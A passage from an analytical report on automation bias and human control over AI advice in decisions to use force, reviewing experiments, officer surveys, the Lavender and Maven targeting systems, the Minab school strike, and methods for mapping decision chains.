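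The experiment is better evidence of who relies on advice than of who relies on it too much. The advice was often correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also got only 53% of the practice questions right on average, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated much higher stakes. Participants played drone operators, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed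 or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

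These effects on behaviour were large and hardly depended on how human the robot seemed. In the online experiment, people reversed 65% of their answers in response to a machine that only displayed text and 68% in response to an animated humanoid.

However, participants could not see the marked image again, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Those who deferred to the robot had been only about 50% confident in their first answer, and in the online experiment participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a partner that seems more capable is fairly reasonable in that position. An official who reads a forecast of an enemy's intentions is in much the same position, whereas an analyst who can look at the photograph can check the AI's advice. The results are therefore a better guide to the later steps of the decision chain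 than to the early ones, although the task concerned targeting within a war and the participants were civilians.

### Military participants

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. When the AI advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

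The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets were volunteers from a single course and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers correct compared with the civilians' 52%. Cadets are also very different from the senior officers and ministers who would advise on a war. Still, the result is good evidence against the view that all military personnel will simply follow the AI's advice.

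The paper's finding on algorithm aversion is less secure. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But it counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and its total of 516 trials is close to the expected number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser, about 524 (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions). The 45% therefore appears to include many trials in which people were right to begin with and had nothing to change.

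Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The official investigation supports only the weaker claim that an officer overlooked the correct altitude on a console. Wrongly ignoring a machine can be as deadly as wrongly trusting it, so evaluators need to look for both errors.

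### What the experiments leave out

In all three experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but software in an operations room often displays its recommendation at the start. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate first could reduce overtrust, and cite an experiment on meal planning in which prompts to think analytically reduced it. If they are right, people who see the recommendation first may defer to it more than participants in the three experiments did.

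Participants also received very simple advice, either a one-word classification or a few scripted lines. A language model can produce a page of plausible reasons for its recommendation, and more when someone objects. These experiments cannot show whether that makes errors easier or harder to catch.

The participants also did not have months to get used to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because checks on an accurate system rarely find anything. If software makes one mistake in 1,000 reports, an analyst who reads 30 reports a day will come across a mistake about once a month. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that uncritical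 deference also increases under the kind of pressure typical of war.

### What people say they trust

Surveys are easier to run with senior officers than experiments on behaviour, but they measure attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at random to estimate the effect of each. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine scenarios about a new military AI technology and rated their trust in it. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated it.

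On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it and international rules applied. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The officers' ratings are only weak evidence, because an officer can have sensible views about which systems deserve trust and still miss a particular error. Officers who trust accurate systems most may also check them least, a pattern Lyell and Coiera found. Although the article is about strategic decisions, its scenarios begin with the United States already in a large war, so the ratings do not directly concern the decision to start one.

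The same caution applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study that compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. Many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none who had the robot adviser described following it blindly. But people can be wrong about what influenced them. Participants who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons. They would have done so whether they had thought independently or rationalised their agreement afterwards.

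Public opinion is even less direct evidence of how people behave. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, separate from the sample in the aircraft experiment. Support for military AI fell as the software took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Voters may therefore object to a machine that launches an attack but not to one that advises a leader to launch it, even if the leader always follows the advice.

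### Options that never reach the leader

Participants in the behavioural experiments saw both possible answers, but a leader may never see a good option that the software dropped earlier in the decision process.

Suppose planners could offer twelve responses to a border incident, and the software displays the three with the highest predicted chance of success. A missile strike on a radar station has a measurable result within hours. Quiet talks through a third country may work better, but their success is harder to define and records of past talks are patchy. The software may then rank the talks fifth, and not display them, simply because it has less data on them.

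Human staff have always left out options too. Vold, a philosopher who sees promise in decision support, counts narrowing and ranking options among its benefits, and a president with ten minutes to choose from twelve options would probably agree. But a president can ask an adviser what was left out and why. To learn the same about software, someone needs a record of the discarded options and enough time to read it.

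There is little direct evidence of how much software narrows the options in practice, and none of the experiments above tested it. The crisis simulations give some reason for concern, because none of Payne's three models ever chose an option that conceded anything to the opponent. If models like these drafted the list of options, a leader who wanted to concede something might have to think of the concession without help.

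### False certainty

A forecast may also persuade leaders that they know more than they do. A model might give an 80% chance of a quick victory, provided that the enemy's allies stay out, its troops fight no harder than expected and supplies keep moving. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, all three will hold only 73% of the time, and the chance that they hold and a quick victory follows is about 58%. A quick victory might still be possible if an assumption failed, but a leader who remembers only the 80% will overestimate the chance of one.

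Renic bases his case against AI in these decisions largely on this problem. He considers two principles from the just war tradition. One says that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. The other discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike or a temporary no-fly zone, when it is likely to escalate into open war. Both depend on estimates of what will happen, so they look more suitable for machine prediction than any other part of just war thinking. Renic thinks leaders should be careful for that very reason.

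He argues first that the predictions will probably be poor, because the data cover only what people can count. The Global Firepower ranking, for instance, compares 145 militaries by size, equipment, finances, geography and resources, but it cannot include morale, will or luck, which have often decided wars.

The second part of Renic's argument would apply even if the predictions were good. He fears that leaders given a percentage chance of winning will stop asking what winning would mean, what a just peace requires and how much suffering it is worth. He wants them to keep what he calls a tragic sensibility, an awareness that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and ambition is dangerous. In Vietnam, he writes, American officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics, treated the number of enemy dead as the measure of progress, and neglected the country's history and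 culture.

Vietnam shows that leaders can let numbers replace judgement even without AI. A forecast can also remind leaders of uncertainty. A minister who expects an easy victory might reconsider after reading that the chance of failure is 40%. The effect probably depends on how the software presents its forecast and whether anyone questions the assumptions. Renic's claim that AI will make leaders less aware of uncertainty is plausible but untested, as he offers no experiment. But it directly concerns the decision to use force, unlike most of the evidence on automation bias.

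Erskine describes a related danger, which she calls the risk of predicted permissibility. Rules that limit the use of force often require leaders to judge what will happen. Under some readings of the law, for example, a state may strike first in self-defence only if an attack is imminent. Reasonable people can disagree about whether troops massing at a border meet that standard. If software reports an 87% probability of attack within five days, it may make this disputed judgement look settled. The leader still believes in the rule and sincerely claims to follow it, but now relies on the software's estimate to decide what the rule permits.

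### A bias towards action

Action bias is the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Renic gives the example of goalkeepers, who usually dive for a penalty kick instead of staying in the middle of the goal. He worries that the screens people use to work with AI will train them into habits of acting that become compulsive. His military example is targeting software in Gaza, where the war had already begun and the people approving strikes were expected to produce strikes.

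The drone experiment, by contrast, suggests that people using AI are not always biased towards force. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who had first identified a target as civilian were less willing to reverse their answer than those who had first identified an enemy. It was therefore easier for the robot to dissuade participants from killing than to persuade them to kill. The participants were volunteers with nothing to gain from firing, so the result doesn't show how a commander under pressure would behave.

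In a real crisis, the bias could come from the software's task rather than its user. A system built to produce targets or strike plans will keep producing them and may never list waiting as an option. Leaders who want to wait must then refuse each new recommendation. A leader with a 95% chance of refusing each of 20 proposals has only a 36% chance of refusing all of them, if the decisions are independent. Leaders who have already refused several may become firmer, or they may tire of refusing.

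### Loss of skill

People who rarely practise a judgement get worse at it. Erskine counts this among the effects of automation bias. It can happen to a whole branch of an army, as with the Patriot crews. They had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, although mainly because of what they trained for.

In decisions about whether to use force, the loss of judgement would probably begin with junior analysts. Today's senior analysts spent years comparing photographs and reports, and learned how often a source misleads. If software takes over that work, the agency will notice no difference at first, because its senior staff still have that experience. A decade later, the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes may never have done the work without it.

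Skills fade over years, so a short experiment like the cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, cannot detect the loss. An agency could check for it by having its analysts do some assessments without the software each year and comparing the results. It would need to start before the software arrives to have a baseline.

### The belief that the machine shares responsibility

The other risk Erskine identifies is misplaced responsibility, the belief that a machine has taken over part of a leader's duty to show restraint. This belief can cause harm even when leaders care about the rules on the use of force. If they wrongly assume that the software has already applied the rules, nobody applies them.

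The experiments show that people can defer to a machine without believing that it will take the blame. In the laboratory experiment, Holbrook and colleagues had the robot stress that the final decision was the participant's, yet most people still reversed their answers when it disagreed. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way, so they seem to have followed it at least partly because they thought it was competent. Telling leaders that they remain responsible is worthwhile, but it will not by itself make them check the advice.

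Bode doubts that anyone can neatly separate the human's share of a decision from the machine's. When software selects the information and a person chooses between its suggestions, the ability to choose and act comes from both together, which she calls distributed agency. She places ways of working on a spectrum from more human choice to more machine influence. This is a useful description of how decisions are made, but it could make misplaced responsibility worse if leaders took it to mean that the machine shares the blame, when only people can answer for the result.

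### Where judgement is said to narrow

Annett and Giordano arrange several of these effects by the amount of autonomy a system has. Their scheme has five levels.

| Level | What the system does | Predicted effect on people | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | They think with more information and keep analytical control | Too much confidence in the data |
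| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, makes forecasts, shapes courses of action | The way it frames the choice influences them before they deliberate | Fewer options and early bias |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | They hand over mental work and engage less deeply | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions within a set mission | They defer because it seems reliable | Responsibility spread across many people |
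| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions | Their judgement no longer operates when the action happens | Escalation, unclear command and unclear responsibility |

Most decision support on whether to resort to force would belong to the first two levels, and automated self-defence would belong to the last two. On this scheme, human judgement begins to narrow at level 2, before anyone has handed a decision to a machine.

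The scheme is a proposal for military operations in general, not a finding, and the drone experiment does not fit it well. A robot that only gives a second opinion on an image belongs at level 1, where people should keep analytical control, yet most participants deferred to it when it disagreed with them. Annett and Giordano say that the risk comes from weaker human engagement, not from autonomy alone. An evaluator could use their table as a list of effects to look for, but should not assume that a system is safe because it is at a low level.

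### The case for using the advice

The human judgement that AI advice might weaken is often poor. Renic writes that states have gone to war out of revenge, fear, love and frustration. He concedes that software without grievances or passions might help leaders recognise wars they cannot win. It might also be less prone to groupthink, in which advisers suppress their doubts to preserve agreement.

In Erskine's report, Holmes and Wheeler make the most developed argument that AI could improve decisions about going to war. They start from the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself out of fear, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Leaders can escape the dilemma if they accept that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own behaviour may have caused that fear. Holmes and Wheeler call this awareness security dilemma sensibility. They think AI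 could strengthen it by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts miss.

AI advice can widen a leader's judgement. For example, an adversary might put its missile forces on alert, and a president's advisers might see this as preparation for an attack. Software might show that the same forces went on alert after each of the president's last four military exercises in the region. The president would then have a second explanation, and a reason to call the adversary before doing anything else.

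Holmes and Wheeler do not want leaders to rely on AI advice alone. They warn that too much dependence on data could make diplomacy impersonal, and that trust between leaders often comes from meeting face to face. One of their thought experiments concerns Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for a real attack. The experiments show how such advice could help, but not that leaders in a crisis would ask for or listen to it. Bode warns more generally about plans to combine the strengths of people and machines, because handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains and can create new weaknesses, such as failing vigilance.

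A parallel argument concerns fighting a war. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the common view that AI will make military decisions more accurate and so help soldiers who want to avoid harming civilians. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who refuses a tool that could reasonably reduce such harm is not morally innocent either. This is a fair point if the tool does reduce harm, which has to be shown for each tool and use.

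### Better average decisions and fewer caught errors

Advice can improve decisions on average while making people worse at rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose software gets 950 out of 1,000 assessments right. A team that accepts everything also gets 950 right and catches none of the 50 errors. A more sceptical team catches 20 of the errors but overrules 38 correct assessments, so it gets 932 right. The first team is right more often, but it has no control over the outcome because it approves every assessment.

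Which team a government should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The sceptical team prevents 20 machine errors but wrongly rejects 38 more correct assessments, so it does better only if a machine error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected assessment. That may not be true for routine satellite images. With warnings of attack, accepting a false one could start a war, while rejecting a true one might lose some hours of preparation or, in the worst case, the forces that the attack destroys. A government should compare these harms before it decides how sceptical its staff should be.

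Random advice, like the robot's in the drone experiment, can show whether people tell good advice from bad, but not whether a good system would have improved their average performance. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly during practice and then changed an answer after AI advice. Among those who knew least about AI, about half of the changes were from wrong to right, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. This difference suggests that people can learn to be selective about a machine's advice, but the researchers did not train anyone, so something else about the knowledgeable participants may explain it.

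## What targeting in Gaza and Iran shows about human checks

Outside the laboratory, the best public evidence on how people check a machine's advice about using force comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Both cases concern decisions about whom or what to strike during a war, so they are only indirect evidence about a government's decision to start one. Most of the detail comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

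### Lavender

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. Sources told +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication, that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, including low-ranking suspects, and their homes for possible air strikes (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*).

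The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source, excerpted in Longreads (2024), called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to Common Dreams, a source identified as B. also spoke of "just a few seconds" and mentioned checks that officers had done "at first", which suggests they checked less as the war went on.

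According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the data are only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male does make the final decision, and the software has only advised. An evaluator would still need to know what the decision depended on.

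The column also repeats +972's report that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them. The check the source described would catch a mistake only if the person marked was a woman. Spending ten minutes on each target would not have caught more mistakes if officers had still checked only that the target was a man.

Of the six conditions of control, information failed most clearly, because the officers had hardly any evidence besides the machine's output. It is less clear whether they had enough time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, compared with about 200 hours at 20 seconds each, so an army that wanted to use the whole list quickly had a reason to keep checks short. But the source described 20 seconds as normal practice, not as a deadline after which the target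 would escape. To find out whether these officers were unable to judge or had stopped judging, someone would have to give them the raw intelligence and more time, and see whether they rejected more targets.

Two other systems reportedly reduced the officers' role further. Where's Daddy? monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, and Habsora identified buildings to bomb "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. If these reports are right, software proposed both whom to strike and when, and the officer could only approve or reject the proposal.

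### Maven

The American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The software company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system in March. He said Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed weapons and directions of attack. Commanders could do all this from one system instead of eight or nine.

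While the United States was planning its attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role for Claude, which helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, and Israel had hit 3,400. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Normally, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star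 officer, approves it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and had begun phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian figures range from 156 (a local prosecutor) to 182 (state media).

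The school building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, that the school got its own entrances, and that it had an outdoor play area by 2017. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Even so, the US government has not admitted that it hit the school. President Trump said in June that he didn't think it had, and in July that a mistake or old intelligence was possible.

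The account of how the strike happened comes from anonymous officials, though several news organisations have reported the same outline. According to the New York Times, a preliminary military investigation found that Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which labelled the school as a military target. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this information was not shared widely enough to reach the people who developed targets.

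CNN added the most serious allegation on 7 July. Citing three sources, it reported that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the target database. Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds from CNN's report that both of the military's target databases showed that the information needed updating before use. In the last stage before the war, senior Pentagon officials kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets, so analysts first updated mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority sites were still out of date when the attack began, some by ten years.

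Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also reduced the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. One former official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these changes, but that may be too strong. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he was still at the Pentagon, and nobody has shown that the office would have checked this school before the bombing.

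No public account yet shows who approved the target or whether that person saw a warning about this particular building. One of the Washington Post's sources said the planners believed the building was a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby.

### Where the Minab chain failed

The table follows the reported events along the decision chain. Its entries are only as reliable as the anonymous accounts behind them.

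| Step | What reportedly happened | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites recorded the fence, the entrances and the play area | None |
| Combining data | The analyst's finding and the surveillance tool's results did not reach the target record | Information |
| Assessment | Analysts under pressure updated mobile threats first | Time |
| Choosing targets | Officers took coordinates from the old record | Information |
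| Legal and civilian-harm review | Work on the no-strike lists had stopped; what lawyers saw is unknown | Probably information |
| Authorisation | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Willingness to judge |
| Execution | The missiles hit during school hours | Unknown |

The people responsible for the strike were never told that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders were warned that many records were too old to trust, but they did not act on the warning. Acting on either piece of information would probably have been enough to prevent the strike. An image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the schoolyard, so an analyst who followed the general warning and checked a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the school.

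There was probably time to check the targets. If a fresh check took half an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. The half-hour is an assumption, and the full target list was much longer than 1,000. But the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so much of the time pressure probably came from superiors and not from the enemy.

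One of the Washington Post's sources said that the building "had been an approved strike target". If the approver saw only a record that described a military site, the approval could not correct the error, and even a conscientious commander would have given it. The approval is much harder to defend if the approver also knew that the record was overdue for checking. An evaluator would need to know what was on the approver's screen to tell which of these happened.

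According to the New York Times, many officers shared the duty to verify the data. Sharing that duty is a much stronger safeguard when the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If five reviewers each miss one error in five, independently of one another, all five will miss the same error only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5). But if they all read the same outdated record, they may all miss the error every time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which calls for reform, explains that American forces had in recent years come to require several intelligence sources, advice on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that a target was lawful. These requirements are useful only if the sources are separate and somebody consults them.

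Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that in both cases senior people made a general decision, before most of the strikes, that lowered the standard of checking for all of them. In Gaza they permitted the adoption of Lavender's lists, and in the Iran campaign they chose to go ahead with old data. A test of individual approvals could miss these decisions, even though the people who made them probably had more time and authority than anyone who later reviewed a single target.

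### Whether AI chose the school

Nobody has shown that AI selected the school. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list.

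Klare, however, writes that according to Central Command's preliminary assessment the school was on an AI-generated target list, although he also calls AI's role unclear. These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have taken an old entry from the database, given it a priority and passed it on, in which case the software spread a human mistake without making one of its own. The reported error was in a database record, not in the reading of an image, so data on how accurately Maven recognises objects do not help here (about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times).

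AI could also have contributed by speeding up the campaign until the staff could no longer keep up. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA's analysts. This is plausible, but CNN's sources attribute the rush to demands from senior officials, who could have made those demands without AI. The military has made the same kind of mistake before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten misidentified civilians in 2021.

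According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think more automation would help, for instance by comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and flagging differences for a person to review. That would have given the planners a second source, and the school's play area was visible on Google Earth. But the databases already contained warnings and commanders reportedly went ahead anyway, so another warning would have helped only if someone had been required to respond to it.

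### The unpublished investigation

By 5 March, an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the strike, Reuters reported (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A formal investigation followed, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The officer in charge of the investigation, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April.

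Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the investigation into the strike on an Iranian girls' school was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. That month, Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the military had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

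In mid-October, top Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). There was still no public sign of the report in early December 2026. In 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul.

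Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The secrecy also makes it harder to learn where control failed, because the interviews could show who saw the warnings and what they thought the warnings meant.

### What carries over to a decision to go to war

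Old information can mislead a government that is deciding whether to attack, just as it misled the officers who chose targets in Minab. A leader might order a strike on a weapons plant because nobody recorded that it had closed years ago. The Minab error was also more closely connected to the decision to attack than most targeting errors are, because planners had to prepare the first day's targets before the president gave the order to begin. Any estimate of civilian deaths that he received would have depended on the same records, and a record that described the school as a military site would have left its children out of the estimate. The estimates he saw, if any, are not public.

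The habit of assuming someone else has checked could carry over as well. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. China was not a party to that war, so the mistake could have led to a separate conflict, as the false report about the Chinese ship could have in 2026. Intelligence for a leader usually passes through more agencies than a target does, so each agency has more opportunity to rely on the others to check it.

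Pressure from above probably affects decisions to use force as well as targeting. CNN's sources described such pressure during the final stage before the war, when leaders would also be asking for assessments and options. An agency that has to produce targets, assessments and options at the same time may put off checking whatever seems least urgent.

The leader faces one decision, so they cannot fall into the routine of someone who approves hundreds of strikes a week. The evidence from Gaza is more relevant to the analysts and warning officers under the leader.

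High rank may make it easier or harder to check a target properly. The officers who used Lavender worked within a policy their superiors had set, and the Americans who vetted targets had superiors demanding more targets. A head of government can usually order another week of checking, but is also further from the raw evidence than anyone else in the chain. Officials may also hesitate to tell a leader who has nearly decided that the file is out of date.

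Mistakes in targeting are also easier to discover than mistaken decisions to go to war. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days what had gone wrong in Minab, where they could compare a destroyed school with the record.

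## How to map a decision chain and find its weak points

Journalists traced the Minab strike backwards from a destroyed school. An evaluator trying to find a weak point before it causes harm has no such outcome to start from, so they have to draw the decision chain first, then ask at each step how a good reason to stop could get lost. NATO researchers, safety engineers and computer scientists have developed methods that help with this, though none specifically for decisions to go to war.

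### Who knows how the chain works

A written procedure lists who must approve what, but it usually leaves out what the approver sees on the screen, which details the software dropped on the way, and what happens if nobody answers in time. The people most likely to know these things are the integrators, the project managers, interface specialists, lawyers and engineers who fit software into an organisation. Müller and colleagues, who write specifically about resort-to-force decisions, place integrators between two groups that know little about each other's work. Developers understand the model but often have little training in politics or military affairs, while the ministers, officers and analysts who use it seldom understand the technology in depth.

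Müller and colleagues give an example from 2025, when senior American officials discussed an upcoming military operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's iPhone had saved a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Nobody hacked the app, and its encryption worked. A developer who tested only the app would have found no fault, because the fault lay in how the officials' phones, contacts and app worked together. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that well-trained integrators would have noticed the risk, but they made that judgment in hindsight.

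*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) provides broader evidence from 695 documented incidents with AI systems that act for their users. What users could know, see, stop and undo when something went wrong depended on how the system had been set up as well as on the model. An evaluator can therefore ask the integrators what each person in the chain can know, see, stop and undo.

Integrators may not answer frankly. Some are temporary contractors, and Müller and colleagues warn that such contractors may keep quiet about problems when the users outrank them. An evaluator should interview integrators without their superiors present and compare their answers with the system's logs. Even integrators may not know about every shortcut users take. In a 2003 American trial of military planning software, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible options.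 A leader who finds the official system tiresome may have an aide consult a public chatbot instead, and the map should include that route.

### A crisis with twelve minutes

Suppose two hostile states, Arden and Boral, are at peace. Arden's satellites detect missile launchers leaving their shelters in Boral. Arden's software predicts that Boral will attack Arden's air bases 12 minutes after the first movement, and recommends destroying the launchers before then, which would be a resort to force.

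| Step | Minutes in the full procedure | Minutes in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 1 |
| AI assessment | 1 | 1 |
| Staff verification | 4 | 0 |
| Legal and political advice | 4 | 4 |
| Leader's deliberation | 4 | 4 |
| Transmission | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **12** |

The full procedure takes four minutes too long, so the watch officer skips staff verification. Skipping the legal advice would have saved just as much time, but the leader would notice the lawyer's absence sooner than a skipped check in another building.

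The leader still has four minutes and still makes the decision, but bases it on an assessment that nobody has checked. Humans may therefore lose control before the approval, when the assessment leaves the watch officer's desk.

The deadline also came from the software. If the launchers were moving for an exercise, there was no deadline, and staff verification was the step most likely to reveal that.

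The shortened procedure has no slack either. If each of the five remaining steps has a 10% chance of running late and none finishes early, Arden will miss the deadline 41% of the time.

### Changing one condition at a time

NATO's research group on human control used scenarios, or short stories about people and AI working together. One of those in NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published in December 2025, concerns an armed ground robot in a tunnel, which is a matter of fighting a war. An evaluator can use the same approach for a decision to start one:

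1. Write a realistic scenario.
2. Mark the critical decision points, where somebody's choice could change what happens next.
3. Rate how much control each person has at those points.
4. Change one condition and rate them again.

For the ratings, Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* sets out six dimensions that an earlier NATO team developed: freedom to choose among all the available options, ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. A person can have more or less of each.

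In the Arden crisis, the obvious condition to change is the time available. With 20 minutes, the whole procedure fits with four to spare, and with 16 it only just fits. With 12, there is no time for staff verification, and with eight, another four minutes must come out of the legal advice or the leader's deliberation. An evaluator who tried only the 20-minute version would conclude that the analysts check every assessment. Other good variations would be the conditions Boardman and McNeish mention: jammed communications, more systems than people can supervise, and more information than they can process.

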